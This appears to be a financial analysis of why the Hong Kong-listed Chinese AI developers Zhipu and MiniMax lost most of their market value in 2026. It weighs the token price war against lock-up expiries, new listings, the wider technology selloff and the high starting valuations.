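|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | JP Morgan, MiniMax | 2026–27: up 34–74%; 2028–30: down 5–21% | Change not reported | 1,100 to 400 |
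| 21 July | JP Morgan, Zhipu | Apparently little changed | 30 to 20 times 2030 earnings | 2,400 to 1,600 |
| 21 July | JP Morgan, MiniMax | Apparently little changed | 30 to 20 times 2030 earnings | 240 to 160 |
| 16 August | JP Morgan, Zhipu | 2026–30: up 6–10% | 20, unchanged | 1,600 to 1,800 |
| 16 August | JP Morgan, MiniMax | 2026: unchanged; 2027–30: up 11–21% | 20, unchanged | 160 to 260 |
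| 6 September | Jefferies, Zhipu | 2026–29: up 37–119% | 50 to 30 times 2026 ARR | 1,299.80 to 1,183.79 |
| By 12 September | Huatai, Zhipu | Up | 27 to 20 times 2029 sales | Not reported |
| 5 October | Goldman Sachs, Zhipu | 2026–28: up 3–12% | Not reported | About 1,610 to 1,560 |

Morgan Stanley was more optimistic than most. In August it raised its target for Zhipu from about HK$990 to HK$1,700 because the company had found more computing power and new funding. It also thought that Chinese developers were moving from competing on price to charging for intelligence, according to 龙's *摩根士丹利上调目标价近72%，智谱涨超4%*. The cheap Flash models of the following weeks did not fit that view well. In the same note, Morgan Stanley lowered its target for MiniMax to HK$900 because it expected more of the company's growth to come later.

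JP Morgan still named Zhipu among its top picks on 24 September, alongside Alibaba and Tencent, as 新浪网 reported in *小摩：予中国AI价值链行业建设性看法，首选阿里、腾讯及智谱* (2026). The bank expected the Chinese AI industry, from chips to applications, to earn operating profit of $544 billion between 2026 and 2030, a third of it from models and applications.

Brokers disagreed far more about MiniMax. In October, Jefferies kept a buy rating and a HK$533 target, according to 中金在线's *富瑞：MiniMax-W(00100) M3.1 Flash模型有望重新定义AI Agent能力与成本效益* (2026). Morgan Stanley kept its overweight rating and considered the new M3.1 Flash competitively priced, according to 中金在线's *大行评级｜大摩：维持MiniMax“增持”评级，M3.1 Flash定价具竞争力* (2026). Its target was still HK$900, according to DoNews' *摩根士丹利维持MiniMax“增持”评级，目标价900港元* (2026). That was almost three and a half times JP Morgan's August target of HK$260. Most of the expected profit is several years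 away, so small differences in assumptions about prices and margins can produce gaps this large.

### Daiwa expects slower ARR growth

Daiwa wrote on 5 November that recent price cuts might offset a considerable part of the revenue developers would gain from higher use in the near term, according to Zhitong Finance. It expected ARR to keep growing, but more slowly.

The faster use grows, the smaller the share of the revenue gain that a price cut removes. If a developer's realised price fell by 25%, like Daiwa's price index, while its volume doubled, revenue would rise by 50% instead of 100%, losing half the gain. If volume rose by only 50%, revenue would rise by 12.5% instead of 50%, losing three-quarters of the gain.

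Zhipu's goal was to raise its ARR from $1.6 billion in August to $2.4 billion in December, a 50% increase. That takes 50% more tokens at steady prices, but twice as many as in August with prices down 25%, and Zhipu has to find the computing power to serve them.

Daiwa kept buy ratings on both shares but ranked Zhipu fourth and MiniMax fifth of the five it recommended, behind Alibaba, Tencent and Kingsoft Cloud. For now, it preferred companies that rent out computing power or have signed contracts for future work. These companies can benefit when cheap tokens increase use, whichever developer's model customers choose.

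## October to December 2026: MiniMax falls below its offer price

MiniMax closed at HK$160.70 on 22 October, below its January offer price of HK$165 for the first time. Three days earlier it had released a new model at less than half the price of M3. Zhipu closed at HK$460.80 on 22 October, 85% below its June high but still four times its offer price.

### M3.1 Flash

MiniMax released M3.1 Flash on the evening of 19 October. Caixin reported that it was the company's first new text model in more than four months. MiniMax said it was nearly three times as fast as M3 and better at agent tasks, programming and operating a computer. A more capable Pro version was to follow soon, according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax跌破发行价，盘中一度跌超7%* (2026).

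| Yuan per million tokens | M3 | M3.1 Flash | Change | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2.1 | 1 | −52% | 1 |
| Cached input | 0.42 | 0.1 | −76% | 0.02 |
| Output | 8.4 | 4 | −52% | 4 |

MiniMax charged the same prices for input and output as DeepSeek had set for V4.1 Flash in September, but five times DeepSeek's price for cached input.

A hundred of the agent requests from earlier sections would cost 2.70 yuan on M3.1 Flash, 64% less than the 7.56 yuan they would cost on M3. MiniMax said the total cost of agent work fell by 70%, which would also require the new model to use about 16% fewer tokens for the same job.

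DeepSeek charged 1.98 yuan for those hundred requests off-peak and 3.96 yuan at peak. If it still had the seven peak hours it set in August, a customer sending requests evenly around the clock would pay an average of 2.56 yuan, slightly less than MiniMax's price. A customer working from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. would pay DeepSeek about 3.52 yuan, so MiniMax would be almost a quarter cheaper. JP Morgan had wanted M3.1 to be much more capable or clearly better value, but the Flash version cost about the same as DeepSeek's.

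The new model also put some of MiniMax's revenue at risk. A customer who moved agent work from M3 to M3.1 Flash would have to use 2.8 times as many tokens to pay the same amount. Business customers supplied about 80% of the company's $800 million ARR in August. If all of that had come from agent work on M3, and all of that work had moved to M3.1 Flash with no growth in volume, ARR would have fallen to about $390 million. The real risk was much smaller, because businesses also buy video generation and subscriptions from MiniMax.

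The effect on profit depends on what the new model costs to run. If a machine could produce three times as many tokens in an hour, the cost of each would fall by two-thirds, about as much as the price. But a model can answer each customer three times as fast without serving three times as many customers, so MiniMax's claim about speed doesn't show whether its costs fell as much as its price.

### The fall on 22 October

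Brokers liked M3.1 Flash and thought it could help MiniMax earn money sooner, according to now財經's *【AI泡沫快爆？】MiniMax「人踩人」急瀉逾7% 插穿招股價*. But investors were already selling AI shares. On 15 October, now財經 had linked a fall in the sector to a major outage at DeepSeek, and AI shares fell sharply again on 20 October, the first trading day after MiniMax's announcement.

On the 22nd, MiniMax fell as low as HK$158.10 and closed down 6.52%. Zhipu touched HK$447 and closed down 7.1%. The Hang Seng Tech Index was also down more than 4% that morning, when MiniMax was down about 6%. Disappointment with M3.1 Flash can't explain much of the day's fall, since Zhipu released nothing and lost slightly more than MiniMax.

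Press reports that week gave different reasons for the fall:

- ifeng named cheap new models from Chinese competitors, the price cuts at OpenAI and Anthropic, slow progress in earning money, and high costs. It added that the model released on 19 October had failed to impress investors.
- Eastmoney put the price war first, alongside the weak Hong Kong market. Its examples were GLM-5.3-Flash, the halved prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 series and M3.1 Flash. It also mentioned lock-up expiries and hesitant buyers from the mainland.
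- Caixin pointed to MiniMax's long wait for a more capable model and to the worldwide fall in technology shares.
- 证券时报's *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026) emphasised investors' falling appetite for risk and noted that profits in the industry were still a long way off. Several other recent listings in Hong Kong had fallen by more than 10%.

Two of the price cuts in Eastmoney's list were no longer news on 22 October. Zhipu had released GLM-5.3-Flash eight weeks earlier, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol a month earlier. These cuts could still have contributed to the decline over the autumn if investors were gradually lowering what they expected MiniMax and Zhipu to charge.

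The timing of Zhipu's fall only weakly supports the idea that OpenAI's cut caused it. The shares closed at HK$916 on 8 September, two weeks before GPT-6 Sol came out, and were at roughly the same level after the cut. When Goldman Sachs upgraded them on 5 October, it described them as 70% below their high, which implies a price of about HK$890. They lost almost half their value between then and 22 October, during a fall in Chinese AI shares that AsiaOne's *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026) attributes to no single trigger.

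### How much the two companies lost

The peaks below are the highest prices during trading. The share counts are market value divided by share price.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | HK$2,980 (22 June) | HK$1,330 (18 March) |
| Close on 22 October | HK$460.80 | HK$160.70 |
| Fall in share price | 84.5% | 87.9% |
| Market value at peak | HK$1.33 trillion | HK$410 billion |
| Market value on 22 October | HK$224.7 billion | HK$56.6 billion |
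| Fall in market value | 83% | 86% |
| Shares at peak | 446 million | 308 million |
| Shares on 22 October | 488 million | 352 million |

The two companies together lost about HK$1.46 trillion, or $187 billion. Zhipu accounts for three-quarters of that.

A lower figure for the combined loss, $150 billion, also appeared in October. The figures most likely differ because the two shares peaked three months apart, so the companies were never worth HK$1.74 trillion at the same time. When Zhipu peaked on 22 June, MiniMax had already lost about 70% of its value. It was probably trading between HK$396, its price on 12 June, and about HK$363, its price just before the lock-up expiry on 9 July. With about 314 million shares, it was worth around HK$120 billion.

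The two companies' combined value peaked that day at about HK$1.45 trillion. By 22 October it had fallen by HK$1.17 trillion ($150 billion). The $187 billion figure is larger because it measures each company's loss from its own peak, which was in March for MiniMax and in June for Zhipu.

A report published in October is unlikely to have used August prices, because both shares had fallen much further by then, although those prices could produce nearly the same figure. On 18 August, Zhipu touched HK$1,000 and MiniMax was at HK$293, as 吕 reported. The combined loss from their separate peaks to those prices was about $147 billion.

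New shares make little difference to either total. Zhipu had 446 million shares in late May, according to Caixin, and about 9% more by October. MiniMax had about 14% more shares than at its peak. Most of the new shares came from a July placing that raised HK$9.54 billion at HK$268 a share, according to 证券时报's *MiniMax三天重挫近40%，跌破上市开盘价！原因是* (2026). That works out to 35.6 million shares.

New shares add to a company's market value, so the fall in market value understates the loss on existing shares. If both companies had kept the same number of shares as at their peaks, the combined loss would have been about $190 billion instead of $187 billion.

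Investors who bought shares in the placing had lost 40% by 22 October, a little over three months later, while those who bought at the offer price in January and held on had lost less than 3%.

MiniMax had $1.32 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June, and the placing added about $1.2 billion after costs. If it kept spending at its first-half rate, it would have had around $2.3 billion left in late October, almost a third of its $7.3 billion market value. Investors were therefore valuing the business, apart from its cash, at about $5 billion. The $2.3 billion estimate could be too high, because MiniMax was spending on computing infrastructure faster than planned. A HK$6.5 billion convertible bond, announced at the same time as the placing, would add equal amounts of cash and debt.

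### What the valuation ratios can show

Huxiu calculated that Zhipu's price-to-sales ratio fell from about 749 at the peak to 129 in October, and MiniMax's from about 317 to 44. The ratios are based on revenue in the twelve months to June 2026, which was about HK$1.74 billion at Zhipu and HK$1.30 billion at MiniMax.

Huxiu divided both market values by the same revenue, so each ratio fell by the same percentage as the company's market value, regardless of any change in revenue forecasts.

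Zhipu's price-to-sales ratio fell to about 17% of its peak. Investors could have expected 83% less future revenue and valued each dollar of it as before, or they could equally have expected twice as much and paid 91% less for each dollar. The ratio is based on past revenue, which is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

Analysts' forecasts fit the second case much better. Zhipu's market value fell from about 360 times expected 2026 revenue at the June peak (using JP Morgan's March forecast) to 28 times in October (using Jefferies' September forecast), a 92% drop in the multiple. The figure of 360 is probably too high, since by June investors must have expected more revenue than JP Morgan had in March. But it would have to be far too high for falling revenue forecasts to be the main reason Zhipu's market value fell.

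MiniMax's ratio of 317 is also flawed because it includes three months of revenue that the company had not yet earned when its shares peaked in March. On 2025 revenue, the latest full-year figure at the time, the ratio was about 660.

August ARR is a more recent measure of sales. Zhipu's market value fell from 36 times its August ARR in early September to about 18 times on 22 October, and MiniMax's fell from 20 times to about 9. Like the price-to-sales ratios, these multiples use a fixed sales figure, so they can't show whether forecasts changed.

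Huxiu also compared the two companies with Anthropic, at the $1.5 trillion valuation some investors were discussing for its listing. Zhipu looked more expensive than Anthropic on past revenue and MiniMax looked cheaper, but the order depends on the measure. The table uses the ARR and gross margins from earlier sections, with the cloud margin for Zhipu.

| Market value as a multiple of | Anthropic, at $1.5 trillion | Zhipu | MiniMax |
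|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the past twelve months | 76 | 129 | 44 |
| ARR | 23 | 18 | 9 |
| Gross profit at the ARR pace | 36 | 73 | 51 |

Zhipu was valued at a lower multiple of ARR than Anthropic because its revenue had risen so steeply over the summer. But Anthropic kept 65 cents of each dollar of revenue as gross profit, while Zhipu's platform kept about 25. Even after Zhipu's shares fell, investors were paying twice as much for a dollar of its gross profit as for a dollar of Anthropic's. That price made sense only if they expected Zhipu's margin to improve or its sales to grow much faster than Anthropic's.

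### From November to the next accounts

Anthropic and OpenAI launched cheaper top models in November, while Zhipu was working towards its target of $2.4 billion in ARR by the end of December. Its market value on 22 October was about 12 times that target and 9 times Goldman's ARR forecast of $3.2 billion, whereas Jefferies had used a multiple of 30 in September. Zhipu could therefore meet its ARR target and still be worth far less than the brokers' price targets implied, unless investors again paid a higher multiple.

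MiniMax's next test was the Pro version of M3.1. If it sold well at a higher price, it would be the first good evidence since the M3 price cut in June that customers would pay MiniMax more for a better model.

Hong Kong requires listed companies to publish accounts only twice a year. The results for 2026, due by the end of March 2027, will be the first to include a full half-year of M3 at its reduced price and the first sales of both companies' new Flash models. They will also test Jefferies' forecast of a lower cloud margin at Zhipu.

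## Other causes, and how much the price war explains

MiniMax and Zhipu had several problems in 2026 that would have hurt their shares even if token prices had not changed. Early investors became free to sell, both companies issued new shares, other AI developers prepared to list, and Chinese technology shares fell steeply after June. Most of these problems explain one company's fall, or one part of the overall fall, much better than the rest.

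### More shares for sale

The first large lock-up expiries came in July, six months after the listings. They freed 5.76% of Zhipu's shares for sale, according to NextFin News' *China‘s Top Two Large Model Firms Seeking Dual Listing in Hong Kong*, but nearly half of MiniMax's. MiniMax's lock-up expired on 9 July, and its shares fell about 24% in two days. Zhipu's shares rose about 13% that week.

The contrast suggests that the extra supply hurt MiniMax, but the two companies' freed shares differed less in value than in percentage terms. MiniMax's were worth about HK$55 billion just before the expiry, and Zhipu's about HK$42 billion at its price on 13 July. Investors were keen to own Zhipu after GLM-5.2 and absorbed the shares easily.

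Both expiries were expected. On 10 June, Yicai was already calling them a major test for the two shares. On 8 July, Wang Yajun of Goldman Sachs said that expiries would not shock the Hong Kong market, according to a Yicai headline. On 7 August, MiniMax's shares were back at HK$363.6, roughly their price before the expiry, even though the freed shares could still be sold. DeepSeek's warning of higher prices had helped. The lock-up expiry probably explains the timing of MiniMax's July fall better than it explains the share price of HK$160.70 in October.

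New shares explain even less of the fall. Both companies arranged share placings in July. If they had given away all the shares they issued between their share price peaks and 22 October, each existing share would have lost about 9% of its value at Zhipu and 12% at MiniMax. They sold the shares for cash, so the actual loss from dilution was smaller.

The Shanghai listing plans had a clearer effect. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) reported that MiniMax signed an agreement on Friday 29 May to prepare for a mainland listing. MiniMax announced the agreement that weekend, and Zhipu announced its own plan on Monday 1 June. That day MiniMax shares fell more than 15% and Zhipu shares more than 8%, while the Hang Seng Tech Index rose, according to a headline from 每日经济新闻. 鞭牛士Bianews' *双双大跌！智谱市值跌破6000亿港元、MiniMax跌破2000亿港元* (2026) reported that both were down about another 8%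 on the morning of 5 June.

Zhipu wanted to raise 15 billion yuan (about HK$17 billion), only 2% of its market value at the high on 29 May. The first day's fall cost shareholders roughly four times as much, so investors must have been worried about something besides dilution. They may have taken the plans as a sign that both companies would need money for years, since Zhipu had earmarked 12 billion yuan of the total for its next base models. MiniMax also released M3 around the same time, so the listing plans may not explain its whole loss.

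According to NextFin News, Zhipu's largest release will free up to 40% of the company's shares for sale in January 2027. That would be around 195 million shares, worth HK$90 billion at the 22 October price. Investors who expect heavy selling in January may have put off buying in the autumn.

Two other recent Hong Kong listings, whose businesses do not depend on token prices, show how much damage such selling could do in October. Manycore, a design-software company, lost more than half its value that month, according to 证券时报. A lock-up covering 92.64% of its shares expired on 19 October, and the shares kept falling even after its managers promised the next day to hold their own for a year. Manycore's revenue had grown by only 1.5%, however, so its investors had other reasons to sell. The toymaker Bloks dropped more than 20% during trading on 22 October after a shareholder sold just 1.56% of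 the company, even though its half-year profit had risen by 30.5%.

### Lost scarcity

In early June, MiniMax and Zhipu were still the only large independent model developers listed on any stock market. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had filed to list in the United States, and Moonshot and the Shanghai developer StepFun were preparing to list in Hong Kong. 吕 argued that investors, who had had only two such shares to buy, would now spread their money across more companies.

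For example, suppose funds want to hold HK$100 billion of model developers' shares, divided equally among the companies available. Each company gets HK$50 billion if there are two, but less than HK$17 billion if there are six, so demand for MiniMax and Zhipu shares falls by two-thirds even if their prospects are unchanged. The real effect should be smaller, because OpenAI and Anthropic would also attract investors who had never considered buying shares in a Chinese developer.

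The timing of Zhipu's rise does not fit this explanation well. In early June, NextFin News was already citing the approaching American listings as a threat to the two companies' scarcity, yet Zhipu's shares then nearly tripled in ten days. Investors either thought the listings were too far off to matter or cared much more about GLM-5.2. Fading scarcity better fits the slower decline after July, though Anthropic had still not listed by late October.

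Listings also give investors a new price to compare other companies with. Huxiu reported that some investors had by then lowered the value they expected for Anthropic from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. A fall of the same proportion would have taken 25% off Zhipu's value.

### The wider fall in technology shares

By mid-October, the STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, had fallen nearly 40% since the end of June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026). The chip designers MetaX and Moore Threads had each lost about half their value. The index had risen about 75% between April and June, and at its peak it traded at more than 80 times expected earnings.

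每日经济新闻 reported that Hong Kong's Hang Seng Tech Index fell 5.03% on 22 October to 3,793.93, its lowest close since September 2024 and 43% below its October 2025 high. A week later the index closed at 3,744.14, and MiniMax and Zhipu each fell more than 6% that day (曾, 2026, *跌近3% 恒生科技指数再创年内新低*).

Analysts and news agencies gave many reasons for the October falls, and few of them involved token prices:

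- On 15 October, investors across Asia sold AI and chip shares because they doubted that the AI boom would last, according to dpa-AFX's *Asian Shares Retreat On Tech Rout* (2026).
- On 20 October, the concerns were high borrowing costs, how companies would finance AI data centres and whether the spending would pay off, the Thai news agency InfoQuest reported.
- On 22 October, oil rose above $110 a barrel as tension grew in the Middle East, and strong Chinese growth reduced hopes of a government stimulus, according to InfoQuest. Soochow Securities also blamed higher American inflation, which made investors expect interest rates to stay high.
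- 中金在线 added that market rumours had set off indiscriminate selling that day. Eastmoney carried a report denying one rumour, that brokers were forcing a chain of sales in leading AI shares.

The wider fall in technology shares explains much more of Zhipu's loss than MiniMax's, because of when each share fell. MiniMax had already lost 83% of its peak value by 13 July, mostly in the spring, when the STAR 50 was rising sharply. It lost a further 28% between 13 July and 22 October, which was less than the STAR 50 lost after June. The wider fall could explain all of this later loss.

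Zhipu peaked only eight days before the STAR 50. Four days after Zhipu's peak, South Korea's main index dropped more than 8% in a day and the Hang Seng Index was heading for its worst week in over a year, according to Zhang (2026), in *Hang Seng Index heads for worst week in over a year*. But the STAR 50's 40% fall leaves much of Zhipu's 85% loss unexplained. If Zhipu's shares had lost 40% twice in a row, they would still have been worth HK$1,073. They fell another 57% below that, to HK$460.80.

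Zhipu's shares also fell much more than the Hang Seng Tech Index in October. They lost almost half their value between Goldman's upgrade on 5 October and 22 October, while the index fell about 10% between 7 and 22 October.

### Weaker models and MiniMax's change of business

Investors had hoped for a larger flagship from Zhipu than GLM-5.3, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash did not impress them either. For MiniMax, investors' changing preferences may have mattered more than any single model. According to NextFin News, investors preferred MiniMax when it listed because consumer apps and foreign markets seemed to offer the most growth. Anthropic's rise and the OpenClaw boom then shifted their attention to coding tools and business customers, and Zhipu became the company they compared with Anthropic.

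MiniMax was also shifting from apps with monthly subscribers to business customers. Its revenue from business customers rose 703.1% in the first half of 2026, to about $73.9 million, and supplied around 75% of the company's growth, Huxiu calculated. The shift helps explain why MiniMax's shares fell in the spring while Zhipu's were still rising. It also made MiniMax more vulnerable to price cuts, because the company was moving into the market where DeepSeek was cheapest.

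### What the peak prices assumed

At its peak, Zhipu was valued at about 1,600 times its 2025 revenue, so its shares could fall a long way without any bad news about the business. If investors expected Zhipu to become either as valuable as Anthropic, at $1.5 trillion, or worthless, its market value of $170 billion in June implied an 11% chance of success, ignoring the discount for waiting. Its $29 billion value in October implied a 2% chance. A fall of nine percentage points in investors' estimate of that chance would therefore have removed more than four-fifths of the company's value.

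High starting share prices explain the size of both falls better than anything else. They explain little about the timing, because the shares had been extremely expensive for months and kept rising. Something had to make investors less confident, and any of the other causes, including the price war, could have done so.

### Whether Chinese customers can pay

Wang Daiming, who wrote the October article on Huxiu, thinks the underlying problem is China's business customers, mostly manufacturers and wholesalers that gain little from AI. Wang adds that they are poorer than American customers. The Chinese research institute CCID found that American manufacturers in its ranking of the 500 largest companies had earned about 4.9 times as much on average as Chinese ones since 2016. Listed Chinese software companies, which ought to be the best customers, made a profit of only about 0.2% of revenue in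 the first half of 2024. Wang concedes that these figures are old.

If Wang is right, Chinese developers can't escape low prices by building better models, and their lower valuations may be permanent. But Zhipu's accounts don't fit the argument very well. In 2025 its gross margin was far higher on models installed for its more traditional customers, state-owned enterprises and banks, than on its cloud platform. Those customers were also harder for a rival to take, whereas a cloud customer could switch by changing a few lines of code. The low cloud margins therefore seem to result more from competition than from poor customers.

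China's mix of industries also changed very little between June and October, so customers' limited budgets could have brought the shares down only if investors had overlooked them at the peak and noticed later. The thin margins in the half-year accounts may have drawn some investors' attention to those budgets.

### Price announcements and share moves

If cheaper tokens were the main cause, the shares should have fallen most on days when rivals cut prices, and by much more than the market. The table compares days with price news to other days of large moves. The figures for 8 October come from 金融界's *港股收评：恒指跌1.43%、科指跌2.89%创两年新低* (2026).

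| Trading day | Main news | Zhipu | MiniMax | Hang Seng Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | DeepSeek discounts V4-Pro by 75% and cuts cached input | −3.4% | −10% | |
| 1 June | Shanghai listing plans; M3 released around this time | Over −8% | Over −15% | Up |
| 17 July | Moonshot had launched the expensive Kimi K3 the day before | −40% in two days | | Over −4% |
| 7 August | DeepSeek had warned of higher prices the day before | +16% (morning) | +22% (morning) | |
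| 18 August | DeepSeek's higher prices had taken effect the day before | −16.6% (midday) | −12.2% (midday) | |
| 10 September | DeepSeek releases the cheaper V4.1 Flash | −10.3% | −9.0% | |
| 8 October | Fall in AI and chip shares | Over −7% | Over −13% | −2.9% |
| 20 October | MiniMax had launched M3.1 Flash the evening before | −6.4% | | |
| 22 October | General fall in Hong Kong | −7.1% | −6.5% | −5.0% |
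| 29 October | General fall in Hong Kong | Over −6% | Over −6% | −2.8% |

Any estimate of the price war's effect should first subtract the part of each move due to the wider market. On 8, 22 and 29 October, the two shares fell roughly twice as far as the Hang Seng Tech Index. These were unusually bad days, so the normal ratio may be lower. If the shares had also fallen twice as far as the index on 10 September, the index would have had to fall about 5% to account for their losses, matching its crash on 22 October. DeepSeek's new model is a much likelier cause. The index is an imperfect measure of the wider market because both companies joined it on 8 June, according to Caixin, so large falls in their shares also pull it down slightly.

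The remaining move is strong evidence only if it is unusually large for these shares. MiniMax fell more than 13% on 8 October without a prominent price announcement, which was more than it fell when DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. A 9% or 10% fall was therefore not rare enough to prove much by itself. The stronger evidence for a DeepSeek effect is that the shares rose when DeepSeek announced higher prices in August and fell when it announced lower ones in September.

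When several things happen on one day, the comparison can't divide the move between them. V4.1 Flash was both cheaper and, according to DeepSeek, better than V4-Pro. Investors might have sold MiniMax and Zhipu because of either. Two events come closer to separating price from quality:

- DeepSeek's warning on 6 August concerned prices alone, and both shares jumped the next morning. MiniMax had also just joined Stock Connect, but Zhipu had no such news of its own.
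- Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 and far more expensive, and Zhipu lost 40% in two days. Doubling the index's fall on 17 July would account for only about a fifth of that loss.

Both price and quality moved the shares, but the better rival lowered Zhipu's shares much more than the warning of higher prices raised them.

Losses on the price-cut days explain only a small part of the fall in either company's shares. The losses on 10 September and 20 October alone would have taken Zhipu's shares from HK$2,980 to about HK$2,500, a fall of 16%. MiniMax's losses on the days after DeepSeek's April and September announcements come to about 18%. Adding the 14% by which MiniMax fell further than Zhipu in early June, when it made M3's half price permanent, brings its total to around 30%, compared with an actual fall of 88%.

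These totals count only immediate moves. Investors could have expected a cut and sold earlier, or waited for evidence that customers were leaving. OpenAI's largest cuts came outside Hong Kong trading hours, so any reaction would have come the next day or later. However, Zhipu's shares changed little between the release of GPT-6 Sol and early October. A headline listed with 每日经济新闻's *恒生指数午盘跌2.87%，恒生科技指数跌4.64%* (2026) shows that the Hang Seng Tech Index was down only 1.11% at midday on 24 September.

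Even if investors reacted slowly, the price war doesn't explain all of the share movements. Zhipu's shares peaked two months after DeepSeek's first cuts, when Xiaomi, Tencent and MiniMax had already cut their prices too. Investors tripled Zhipu's value while evidence of the danger was available. MiniMax's shares had lost nearly 30% before DeepSeek cut any prices. Both companies' shares also fell on 18 August, just after DeepSeek became several times more expensive.

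### Price competition behind the other causes

Supporters of the price-war explanation can reasonably reply that price competition made the other problems serious. A technical lead of only a few weeks would be less of a problem if rivals did not then sell an equally good model for a fraction of the price. Being one of only a few such companies adds little value if the company can't earn a profit. Doubts about the return on AI data centres are partly doubts about what their owners can charge for tokens.

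Chang writes in *DeepSeek V4 forces rivals to slash prices, rattling China's cloud providers* that V4 pushed other Chinese developers to rethink how they made money. That pressure existed whether or not investors sold on the day of its release. JP Morgan's forecasts for MiniMax also depended on DeepSeek's prices, whether those prices rose or fell. For MiniMax in particular, the effects of a weak model and a price war are hard to separate, because M3 was about as capable as V4-Pro and customers therefore compared the two mainly on price.

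The reply works less well for the share sales. Zhipu's gross profit in the first half of the year was only about RMB252 million. If that had doubled, its adjusted loss would have fallen from RMB1.96 billion to about RMB1.71 billion, and it would still have needed to raise money because of its research spending. Lock-up expiries, oil prices and American interest rates would also have been the same at any token price.

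Attributing the fall in the shares to the price war also partly reverses cause and effect. Developers cut prices because their models had become similar and cheaper to run, and because customers could switch easily. Moonshot and StepFun would have given investors more shares to choose from even if every developer had kept its prices high. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) described price cuts by American developers as an attempt to keep customers who were leaving for cheaper Chinese models, so the cuts were partly a sign that those models were selling well.

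The price-cut explanation can't be tested if every fall counts as a delayed or indirect effect of price cuts. Kimi K3 is the best test, because a high-priced rival should have been good news for Zhipu if low prices were the real threat. Instead, investors reacted as though Zhipu had lost its best customers. Competition among developers was therefore probably the most important business reason for Zhipu's fall, but price was only one form of that competition. Very high starting valuations and the market's decline made the loss far larger. MiniMax had no clear lead in quality to protect it, so price cuts probably account for more of its fall, though still less than half.
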